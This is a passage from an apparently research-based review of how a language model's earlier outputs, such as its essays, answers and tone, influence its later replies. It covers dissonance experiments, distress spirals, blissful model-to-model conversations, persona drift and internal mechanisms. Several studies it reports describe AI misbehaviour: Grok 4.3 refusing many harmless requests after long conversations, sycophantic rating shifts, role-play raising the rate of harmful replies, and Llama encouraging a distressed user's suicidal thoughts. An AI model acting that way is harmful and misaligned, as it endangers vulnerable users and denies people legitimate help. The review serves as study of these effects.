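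Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried the procedure on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. In the first study, the model wrote 50 positive and 50 negative essays about Vladimir Putin, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. After each essay, the researchers told it to ignore what it had written and rate Putin on four seven-point questions using its broad knowledge. Its ratings were about one standard deviation above the control average after a positive essay and about one below after a negative essay.

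The second study used 900 conversations. In half of the prompts, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the others, they told it that it could choose freely, but added that one kind of essay would be more useful because they already had plenty of the other. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
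| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the matching control, the positive essay raised ratings by 0.95 when GPT-4o had no choice and by 1.24 when it seemed to have one. The negative essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. The shift without a choice was therefore about three quarters as large as the shift with one. Lehr and colleagues attribute some of the shift to what they call a *context window effect*, in which positive text makes more positive text likely. They argue that this can't explain the effect of choice, which they interpret as a functional equivalent of a human sense of self, though they don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious.

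They also considered whether GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice. Claude 3.5 scored 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin, and adjusting for these scores hardly changed the effect of choice on GPT-4o's ratings of Putin. But the two prompts were worded differently, and that wording was still in the context when GPT-4o gave its ratings. The wording that offered a choice might shift the ratings whether or not the model associates the choice with itself.

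Comparing these effect sizes with those found in people is misleading because d depends on how much ratings vary within each group. When GPT-4o had a choice, the d between the two essays was 4.2, much larger than is usual in people. But repeated conversations with one model on one topic may vary much less than people's opinions do, so the same shift can produce a much larger d.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey challenged the interpretation by repeating the first study with a new condition, in which the user supplied the essay. They ran the study through the chat interface, then through the API, and finally as a single text containing the whole exchange, with either the model or the user labelled as the essay's author. In every version, GPT-4o's ratings followed the direction of the essay, whoever had written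 it.

This shows that GPT-4o doesn't have to write an essay for the essay to affect its ratings. Authorship could still matter, because essays it wrote and essays it didn't write could affect the ratings by different amounts. Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so their results don't directly test the effect of choice. They argue that changing a prompt often alters a model's output in unexpected ways, and that this case can be explained without supposing that the model has a self.

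In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues said they had described the model as mimicking human dissonance and had not claimed it had human experience. They also said that new data invalidated the letter's claim about the evidence, so the two groups still disagree.

GPT-4o might also have recognised this classic social psychology procedure and written what a human subject would be expected to say. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested this with another classic experiment, in which a group unanimously gives the wrong answer to a simple visual question. GPT-OSS-120B went along with the group 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models. Lehr and colleagues' prompts followed the usual wording of the human experiments, so GPT-4o could have recognised the procedure,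 but GPT-OSS-120B conformed only when the experiment was named.

### The same words from another author

Commitment to a stated view and the ordinary influence of one-sided text predict different results when an experimenter keeps the text the same and changes only its author. Let R⁺ and R⁻ be the average ratings after a positive and a negative essay. The effect of authorship is then

$$(R^{+}_{\text{own}} - R^{-}_{\text{own}}) - (R^{+}_{\text{other}} - R^{-}_{\text{other}}).$$

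The second bracket measures how much an essay by somebody else shifts the ratings. Suppose GPT-4o gives ratings of 5 and 3 after its own essays, and 4.5 and 3.5 after identical essays from another author. The gaps are 2 points and 1 point, so half of the shift depends on authorship. Cummins and colleagues showed that the second gap is not zero, but the dispute is about the difference between the two gaps.

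Moving an essay into the user's message can affect the rating in another way. A user who pastes in praise of Putin may appear to agree with it, and a sycophantic model would then raise its rating. This would widen the second gap and hide an effect of authorship. Attributing the essay to a stranger would reduce the problem, particularly if the user asks for a rating without expressing a view. The original request also needs to be the same in both versions, because "a positive essay would be more useful" may indicate what the user hopes to hear.

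To test the effect of choice, the experimenter would place the essays GPT-4o wrote when ordered after the invitation to choose, and the essays it wrote when invited after the order. If the same essays led to different ratings depending on which instruction came before them, differences between the essays couldn't be responsible. Repeating the swap with essays by a stranger would show whether the invitation matters only when the model appears to have accepted it.

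Kumaran and colleagues found no effect from an answer credited to another model, while Cummins and colleagues found an effect from an essay supplied by the user. Both results could hold because the texts are so different. An answer of "a" or "b" contains no argument, so its influence depends almost entirely on who gave it, whereas an essay's hundreds of words of praise or criticism can affect later text whoever wrote them.

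A text predictor that keeps each speaker in character would also repeat the assistant's answers more often than somebody else's, so neither result requires a self in the human sense. In the experiment above, this behaviour would count as commitment, because the label saying who wrote the earlier answer would change the result. It would also be a context effect in Cummins and colleagues' sense, because that label is part of the context.

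### The order of questions and the case for consistency

Changing the order of survey questions often changes the answers. A language model's first answer may cause such a change, but the first question can also affect later answers on its own.

In an invented example, a model says yes 60% of the time when asked whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. In other conversations, the user first asks whether the city should ban cars there altogether, and the model says yes half of the time. It then supports the charge 80% of the time after supporting the ban and 40% of the time after opposing it. Asking about the ban first therefore leaves average support for the charge at 60%, even though support is 40 percentage points higher after a yes than after a no. In a different model, the idea of a ban might make a charge seem moderate and raise support to 75% regardless of the first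 answer, which would be an order effect without self-conditioning. Keeping both questions in place and switching the first answer between yes and no would distinguish the two cases.

Strong dependence between answers can be perfectly coherent. If a model's answers come from one consistent set of probabilities, each pair of answers is equally likely in either order:

$$P(\text{ban})\,P(\text{charge} \mid \text{ban}) = P(\text{charge})\,P(\text{ban} \mid \text{charge}).$$

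"Ban" and "charge" each stand for a yes to that question, and the answer after the bar is the one given first. In the example, the left side is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the model is asked about the charge first, it should support the ban in two thirds of the conversations in which it supports the charge, because 0.6 × 2/3 is also 0.4. A much higher or lower figure would mean that the order affects its combined answers.

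Some consistency is a matter of logic. A model that says a bridge is over 100 years old should also say that it is over 50. A model should also apply the same moral principle to two cases that differ only in the names of the people involved. But if its first answer was wrong, the model should correct it, because staying consistent with a mistaken answer produces a second mistake, as in the snowballed hallucinations described earlier.

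Independent marking requires a different kind of consistency, in which every essay is held to the same standard regardless of the marks given to earlier ones. Earlier cases can still be useful when the standard is vague. "Ready for production" doesn't specify how many tests the code needs, so a reviewer may reasonably use a team's previous decisions to learn what it expects. The five people who checked Temkit's items agreed least about code, and the history also affected the models most on code.

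The shift on code may have been an improvement, since more approvals could have brought GPT-4.1 Nano closer to Temkit's labels. Without a history, it gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13, although a third of the code samples were clearly good by those labels. But Gemma's extra confidence after seeing its own answer was unjustified, because the answer added no information and moved its confidence further from the ideal.

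## How tone and expressed mood build up in a conversation

A reply can influence the tone of later replies as well as their verdicts. A model that apologises for one mistake may apologise more heavily for the next, and two models that compliment each other may end up exchanging blessings. *Mood* here means an emotional tone that persists in the text. The experiments below cannot establish whether a model feels anything.

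### Impossible puzzles and repeated rejection

In 2025, the press reported that Google's Gemini models had written self-loathing messages during failed tasks. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) then tested how readily nine models produce such language. The researchers gave each model a task and answered every attempt with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. One asked the model to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step, and the prompt falsely claimed that a solution existed. Other versions used factual questions, real requests from chatbot users, or insulting or sarcastic rejections.

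Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative quotation in each reply and rated it from 0, for no negative emotion, to 10, for extreme distress. An apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, and "I give up" scores 3 or 4. Trying many approaches without emotional language scores 0. When GPT-5-mini rated 260 of the replies again, 78% of its scores were within a point of the originals. Because the score depends only on the most negative quotation, a longer reply has more chances to score high.

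Gemma-3-27B, an openly available Google model, averaged 1.5 on the first turn of the eight-turn puzzles and 5.5 on the last. More than 70% of its eight-turn runs reached 5 or above, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. At the top of the scale, its replies turned into capital letters, broken sentences and rows of crying emoji. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised itself harshly but stayed coherent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely wrote anything stronger than "ugh".

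An earlier version of the test included some solvable puzzles, gave only the word "Incorrect" as feedback, and used a different judge. By the fifth turn, Gemma averaged 4.1 and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-multimodal averaged 3.6, so the escalation isn't unique to Google's models. But Phi's high-scoring replies were mostly garbled, which makes their emotional content hard to rate.

### Separating the rejections from the laments

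Each turn of this test adds another rejection and another of Gemma's own replies, which is often more upset than the last. Soligo and colleagues ran three more tests that help separate the two influences.

| What the context contained | Average score on the puzzles | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections and the model's own replies | 1.5, rising to 5.5 | About 80% |
| Rejections, with the model's replies blanked out | 1.7, rising to 3.4 | About 14% by turn five |
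| Neutral messages such as "Continue", with the model's replies | About 1.7 throughout | Almost none |
| Rejections and replies, all inside one user message | 5.7 by turn eight | 77% by turn eight |

The second row shows the result of replacing each earlier reply with "[Previous response omitted]" but keeping the rejections. The average rose by 1.7 points instead of 4. This is causal evidence of self-conditioning, though the remaining rise shows that the rejections have an effect of their own.

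The last column makes the difference look larger than it is. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and were rounded to whole numbers, 14% would be 5 or above with an average of 3.4, compared with 84% with an average of 5.5. A gap of about two points between averages can therefore appear as a sixfold difference in the share of distressed replies.

Neutral messages produced no rise in distress, and Soligo and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is the main cause. But without rejections, the model wrote little distressed text that could influence its later replies. A rejection probably prompts the first distressed reply, which then stays in the context and makes the reply to the next rejection more distressed. If the feedback and the model's earlier text interact this way, it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the rise each one caused.

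Blanking out a reply removes its content as well as its tone. Five failed attempts at a puzzle are evidence that the sixth will fail, so a model might write more despairingly even if the earlier attempts were calm. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep every failed calculation and rewrite only the emotional language, calm in one version and distressed in another. Soligo and colleagues leave open which elements of the text contribute to the buildup.

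For the last row of the table, they put the whole history into a single user message and introduced each old reply with "Previously you responded". Frustration stayed about as high as in an ordinary chat, so the loop doesn't depend on the markers that software puts around assistant turns. But the wording still identified the replies as Gemma's own, so we can't tell from this test whether authorship matters. It did seem to matter when Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's answer about a city to another model.

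### Continuing a reply that has already turned sour

Prefilling the start of a reply lets researchers study the build-up within a single reply. Soligo and colleagues took 20 replies by the instruction-tuned Gemma that had scored 5 or more, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions, and cut each one off at its first emotional phrase. They also made a second version of each puzzle reply, cut off after 20 tokens, while the tone was still neutral. Claude Sonnet reworded the openings so that Gemma's style would not give Gemma models an advantage.

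The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen2.5 and OLMo then wrote 50 continuations of each opening, and the judge scored only the new text. The earlier conversation, including its rejections, stayed in the context, so the design removes the effect of further pressure but not of past pressure.

The three base models had similar frustration scores. On the puzzles, none averaged above 1.5. On the text questions, their averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and between 5% and 14% of continuations scored 5 or more. Assistant training raised frustration scores in Gemma and lowered them in Qwen and OLMo. After the neutral 20-token openings, 6% of continuations by the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 5 or more, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

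Those percentages come from only ten openings. Gemma's 6% is about 30 of 500 continuations, and one or two unusually provocative openings could have produced many of them. The evidence that training had opposite effects in different model families is stronger, because those effects appeared across the settings. Soligo and colleagues could not say which stage of Gemma's training was responsible because they had no access to the separate stages.

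The base models' low scores are a little surprising if a text predictor keeps its speakers in character. One emotional phrase may be weak evidence about how a reply will continue, especially when the rest of it is arithmetic. Stronger openings had a stronger effect. When the researchers cut replies that had scored 7 or more 200 tokens before the end and had models continue them, no model reliably recovered. Even a version of Gemma preference-trained to stay calm scored 5 or more in 38% of continuations, about as often as the base model and less often than the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

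### Conversations between two copies of a model

Expressed mood can also become increasingly positive. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic reported on conversations between copies of Claude and called their usual endpoint the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that a system tends to reach from different starting points and then stay in. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) notes that the copies had received only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact.

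According to a summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with a tiny vocabulary. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the experimenter described the same sequence and recalled being startled by how similar the transcripts were. In a transcript quoted in the forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, one copy writes that "all words dissolve into the pure recognition they always pointed toward".

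Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation, in which each copy replies slightly more warmly than its partner. If each message is 10% warmer than the one before, the warmth grows about seventeenfold after 30 messages. If each is 10% cooler, only 4% of the original warmth remains. A small difference in a model's habits could therefore determine whether its conversations keep getting warmer, though warmth can't increase indefinitely in real text.

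Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for such spirals in seven models from six companies. Two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!" and an invitation to explore freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted stretches of each conversation into six phases, the last two being spiritual language and compressed symbols. Four models from four different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B) reached these last two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not, so even models from the same company can differ.

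This kind of spiral is only partly self-conditioning. Each copy reads its own messages under the assistant label and its partner's under the user label, so it may be responding to a flattering partner as much as continuing its own words. Pairing different models helps distinguish the two influences, and Ko and Geiping did this in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics.

Researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations began close together and then moved toward different regions for different models. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and conversations still separated by model when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. Most models seem to drift toward a manner of their own, which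 need not be blissful.

Ko and Geiping also measured how separate these regions were, but their score is less informative than it looks. They divided the average squared distance between model A's final replies and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread of A's own replies. Writing W for the average squared distance of a model's replies from their centre μ, the score expands to

$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B)}{W(A)} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}.$$

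They interpret a score above 1 as evidence of separation, and every model passed. But the score can't fall below 1, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score exactly 2. The eight scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and four were below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence of model-specific endpoints.

When different models debated each other, they moved toward their partners' regions, though not equally. GPT-4.1 nano changed easily, while Claude Haiku changed less and its partners took on some of its traits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. Where a model ended up depended on its partner, so some of the movement must have come from the other speaker and not just from the model's own words. The same is probably true when the other speaker is a copy of the same model.

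Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether the mood of a finished conversation also affects answers to unrelated questions. They placed the conversation in the model's context and gave it a survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Scores rose on all four scales, and by more than with the opening instruction alone. This is causal evidence that the history as a whole shifts the outlook a model expresses, but it doesn't separate the two speakers' contributions.

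After these conversations, the models also replied safely to harmful requests more often, especially when the conversation had ended in bliss. But the blissful and other conversations came largely from different models, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual language may have contributed little to the change. Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, whether or not it had reached the blissful phases.

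Newer Claude models may write this way less often. *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed less spiritual behaviour than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The comparison comes from a broad automated audit, so it is weaker evidence about how two copies would behave if left to talk to each other.

### Instructions that lose their hold

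A model can also gradually lose a tone it was told to keep. *Persona drift* means moving away from the character that a model's instructions or training gave it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French or to be joyful. At each round, the researchers tried replacing the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

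Across 200 pairs of instructions, the model followed its own instruction less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to behave as its partner's instruction required, although it had seen only the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to fading attention. When an attention head processes a token, it assigns a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to one. The share that goes to the instruction is

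$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{instruction}} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where α is the weight on token i when the model is at position t. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, this share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

A longer context alone would not produce those steps. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would receive 10% of it at 500 tokens and 5% at 1,000, and the decline would be smooth both during and between replies. Li and colleagues explain the steps geometrically, using a simplified transformer. In their account, the user's text weakens the instruction's influence because it can point in any internal direction, which widens the narrow range set by the instruction. The model's own text stays within that range and so doesn't have this effect.

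Self-conditioning should often help to preserve an instruction. A model that has replied in French for seven rounds has seven French replies in its context, each of which should make another more likely. If it still switches to English, some other influence must be stronger. This argument works less well for instructions that don't affect ordinary replies, such as an instruction to remember a fact. Once the model has replied in English, that reply may make another English reply more likely, so a different influence can cause the first switch and self-conditioning can contribute to later ones.

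Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attention measurements show only that fading attention and persona drift occur together, and they measured the two in models of different sizes. Fading attention could explain why a model stops following its own instruction, but a model that adopts its partner's persona must get it from the partner's messages. The attention explanation gets more direct support from their method for artificially raising attention to the instruction, which they report balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives. Researchers could measure the model's own contribution by editing the history so that its earlier replies all obey the instruction or all break it.

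### Long working sessions

Eight rounds is short for a coding agent. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used three sessions people recorded with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main one was a software project with 9,643 turns, and the other two involved writing and document work. The researchers copied the record at a chosen point, added an unrelated question, and discarded the copy after the model answered, so the questions could not influence one another or the session.

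One question was about the model's favourite programming language. An assistant would typically say it has no preferences, but after a long session a model might choose Python and explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from 3 (fully assistant-like) to 0 (an unhedged personal claim). As a control, the models answered the same questions after filler text with the same length and turn structure.

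For most of the 23 models, answers to five questions about coding had a lower average rating after the real session than after the filler. The gap was at least 0.3 points for 17 models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1, so model family did not predict its size. GPT-5, used as a second judge, agreed fairly well with the first on which answers were more assistant-like (rank correlation 0.75) but less well on the exact label.

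The filler comparison shows that length alone doesn't explain the gap, but it is weak evidence for self-conditioning. The session came from Claude Code, so most of the 23 models had written none of it. The filler also replaced everything in the session, including the user's messages, the code and the results of commands, any of which could have led to a more personal manner. The change didn't always build up slowly, either. Among the Claude models tested for this, some had shifted by the first turn, others shifted only after tens of turns, and one didn't shift at all. *Compaction*, in which software shortens a long record to fit in the context, widened the gap about as often as it narrowed it.

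One result hints that the effect could depend on which model wrote the earlier text. Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no explanation or formatting. After the Claude coding session, four Claude models complied much less often and wrote replies at least ten times as long as they did after the filler. The models from other companies showed neither change. A model may respond more strongly to a history written in its own family's style, or the Claude models may react more strongly to any coding session. Rewriting the assistant's half of the session in another model's style would help show which explanation is right.

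### Which conversations draw a model out of its usual character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity to measure persona drift. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions while playing up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while behaving normally. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activity during role-play to the average during normal behaviour. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual assistant character.

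The axis may be related to the blissful conversations. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end of the axis, both produced mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen was more likely to invent a human life story. Lu and colleagues did not study models talking to copies of themselves, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, which tested how the target models' positions change. All three target models stayed near their usual position during coding and writing tasks. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI, whichever model played the user. Low positions tended to follow emotional disclosures by the user and requests for the model to reflect on itself, describe its experience or write in a particular voice. In one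 case study, Llama's replies to a simulated user in distress eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting Llama's activity along the axis helped to prevent this.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the user's latest message could predict the model's position. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, self-conditioning plays only a minor part in this kind of drift.

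However, the figures don't rule out strong carry-over, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose each reply's position is half the previous position plus a contribution from the user's message, which is −1 for a therapy message and 0 for a coding message. Starting from zero, the therapy conversation moves to −1, −1.5, −1.75 and so on toward −2, while the coding conversation stays at zero. Over 15 turns, with equal numbers of the two conversations, message type explains 96% of the variation in position but only 12% of the variation in the change between replies. Message type predicts position this well, even though half of each position carries over to the next reply, because every message in a conversation is of the same type.

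Including the previous position in the prediction would be a better test, though hidden differences between conversations could still bias the result. Editing the conversation history would test the effect more directly.

Lu and colleagues also instructed the models to play various roles, asked an innocuous question, and followed it with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role instruction was still in the context for the second reply, so it could have caused both the first reply's position and the second's harmfulness. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant character, but the demon gave harmful replies more often, so distance did not fully explain how often replies were harmful.

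## What an earlier answer changes inside the model

Editing a model's history can show that one answer affects the next, but not how the effect travels through the network. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) traced it in 22 open-weight models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect and change. The models come from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral) and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are instruction-tuned and three are base models. The study is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so its findings still need independent replication.

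### Two conversations that differ in one word

Armstrong chose 120 subjects (30 each of activities, foods, animals and social groups) and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each kind. For an activity such as chess, the questions are whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. Each conversation contains two different questions about the same subject. Six questions make 30 ordered pairs, so the 120 subjects give 3,600 pairs.

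The main system prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. People's answers also depend on question order. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) recounts a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Armstrong inserted either Yes or No as the model's own first answer, whereas a pollster can't choose a respondent's first answer. The two versions of each conversation differ only in that one token, so it must cause any difference in the model's second answer.

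The *coupling* is the size of that difference, measured in log-odds. It is the log-odds of a second Yes after a first Yes, minus the log-odds of a second Yes after a first No. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the first and second answers, the coupling is

$$\kappa = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}_2 \mid \text{Yes}_1)}{P(\text{No}_2 \mid \text{Yes}_1)} - \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}_2 \mid \text{No}_1)}{P(\text{No}_2 \mid \text{No}_1)}.$$

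As an invented example, suppose a model is asked whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. The log-odds of a Yes to the second question are 0.4 if the first answer was Yes and −0.6 if it was No, so the coupling is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1. The probability of a Yes to the second question is 60% in the first case and 35% in the second. If the log-odds were 6 and 5, the coupling would still be 1, but the probabilities would be 99.8% and 99.3%, so the model would almost always say Yes to the second question, whatever its first answer.

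Log-odds this extreme are common. When the 19 instruction-tuned models answered the second question on its own, they gave their preferred answer a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs. In Kang's tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, one of the models in Armstrong's study, gave nearly certain answers for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Kang warns against treating such probabilities as if they described a population of survey respondents. Even so, the inserted answer changed the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B.

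This certainty also makes some of the inserted answers unnatural. Every question appears equally often in first and second place, so for about two thirds of the first questions, one of the two inserted answers is one the model would have given less than 1% of the time.

### When a Yes and a No agree

A first Yes makes a second Yes more likely when the coupling is positive and less likely when it is negative. Negative coupling does not imply inconsistency. Someone who says that chess is a sport can consistently deny that it is mainly a hobby, and someone who calls a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable.

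Positive coupling doesn't always mean that a model is consistent. In Qwen3-0.6B, every pair had positive coupling, so calling a food a fruit also made the model more likely to call it a vegetable or a nut. A model this small may mostly be repeating the word "Yes".

Consistency still can't easily explain all of the negative coupling, because some questions should favour the same answer. Five of the six questions about social groups ask about favourable qualities: whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent and respected, and whether they care about the public good. Those five questions form 20 of the 120 possible ordered pairs, or about 17%, and we would expect a Yes to one to favour a Yes to another. But under the survey prompt, only 12% of all pairs had positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Even if all of those were favourable pairs, more than a quarter of the favourable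 pairs must have had negative coupling, meaning that a Yes about one virtue made a Yes about another less likely.

### Following the answer through the network

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state at every position in the text. This running total is called the *residual stream*. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in a hidden state, and a state can lie further forward or back along it.

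For each question q, Armstrong recorded the state h at the first answer's token, once when the answer was Yes and once when it was No. The difference between them at layer l is the question's *commitment direction*,

$$d_q(l) = h_l(\text{Yes}; q) - h_l(\text{No}; q).$$

Simhi and colleagues also compared internal states by measuring the angles between them, but they didn't change the states to see what would happen. Armstrong did, using *patching*, which copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another. Adding the commitment direction to the No conversation gives the answer's token the state it would have had after a Yes, from that layer onward, and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged.

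In the earliest layers, this patch reproduces the whole coupling. It has less effect in later layers because later positions in the text have already received information from the original No. The layer where the patch stops working therefore shows when those positions receive information about the answer. In the Qwen models, the patch kept nearly its full effect until 35% to 65% of the way through the layers, then lost it quickly. In the other families, the effect started to fall after 15% to 30% of the layers and declined gradually.

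Armstrong says that the first answer "writes" the direction at its own token and later positions "read" it. Reading means that attention heads at those positions draw information from the answer's token and that this information changes the second answer.

The similarity of two questions' commitment directions also helps to predict how one answer will affect the other. Armstrong measured this similarity by cosine, which is 1 when the directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. More similar directions tended to go with more positive coupling. The rank correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models and was generally higher in larger ones. A correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's states before the answer, so similar wording doesn't fully explain the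 relationship.

The prediction was weaker when a model was less certain. For the instruction-tuned models, the average correlation was 0.75 when the standalone answer had a probability of at least 99%, and 0.53 when its probability was below 90%. An earlier answer is most likely to change a later one when the model is uncertain, so these changes are also harder to predict.

### Removing one direction

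The similarity of two directions is only correlational evidence. For a causal test, Armstrong averaged the commitment directions of many questions into one shared direction and removed it by *ablation*. This sets every state's position along the direction to the same typical value, so the position no longer carries information. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the typical value, the new state is

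$$h - \big((h \cdot u) - m\big)\,u.$$

Suppose, for example, that a state has only two numbers, (5, 2) after a Yes and (2, −2) after a No, and that u is (0.6, 0.8). The positions along u are 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 and 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4. Setting both positions to 2 turns both states into (3.44, −0.08), so later layers receive the same input after either answer. The two states become identical because they differed only along u. Real states can differ along thousands of other directions, so removing the difference along one could easily have left most of the coupling intact.

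Little of the coupling remained after Armstrong removed the shared direction at every position, throughout the layers where information from the first answer reaches later positions. The 19 instruction-tuned models kept between −3% and 15% of the coupling, where a negative figure means the effect slightly reversed. Removing a random direction from the same layers left 75% to 106%. The three base models kept between −15% and 15% after Armstrong removed the shared direction.

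Armstrong also divided the pairs by how certain each instruction-tuned model was of its second answer. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any group for any model. Removal worked about as well when the model was uncertain, so extreme log-odds can't account for the result. But these percentages come from a line fitted through many pairs, and individual pairs may keep more of their coupling.

Removing the direction only from the first answer's token, at one layer, left between 16% and 88% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models. This fits the timing found by patching, because information about the answer has often already reached other positions by that layer. The result also means that the nearly complete removal depends on changing the activations at the second question's tokens as well.

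The evidence for one direction across topics is strong, though less so in some models. The main ablation used an average over all 24 questions, asked about other subjects, so it tested generalisation to new foods and animals but not to new questions. In a stricter test at a single layer, Armstrong built the direction from three of the four kinds of subject and tested it on the fourth. The shared part accounted for most of the patch's effect in nearly all the models. But in Gemma-2-27B it accounted for 12% of the coupling, while the part specific to each question accounted for 15%.

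### The same answer, read in different ways

The shared direction matters in every model, but the number of attention heads that read it varies. Armstrong ranked the heads by their estimated contribution and copied the outputs of the top ten from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. This reproduced 100% or more of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models and the three base models. The share could exceed 100% because some other heads pushed the answer the opposite way. It was 41% to 79% in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 28% to 40% in those with 70 to 72 billion. Larger models have more heads, so ten make up a smaller fraction of the total, which may explain part of the trend.

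Armstrong moved the model's state a fixed distance along the same direction in the No conversation. The second answer shifted toward Yes for some questions and toward No for others. This shift predicted the coupling fairly well in 19 of the 20 models tested, while the strength of the trace left by the first answer predicted little.

Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions gives some evidence on whether assistant training strengthens carry-over. In the table, each arrow runs from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. The last column gives the share of questions that moved toward No when Armstrong pushed the state in the Yes direction.

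| Instruction-tuned model | Pairs with positive coupling | Average change in the probability of Yes, in points | Questions that moved the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 44% | 9 → 9 | 21% → 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% → 48% | 15 → 9 | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% → 52% | 7 → 17 | 0% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 74% → 12% | 7 → 17 | 0% → 96% |

Training had no consistent effect on how much the first answer mattered, but it always made a second Yes less likely after a first. One possible reason is that base models copy the earlier Yes more directly, while trained models respond more to how the two questions are related. That wouldn't explain Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where negative coupling appeared even between favourable qualities. It is a later release from the same base model as Qwen3-4B, so differences in later training alone seem enough to produce very different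 patterns. The general trend is tentative because only three base models were tested.

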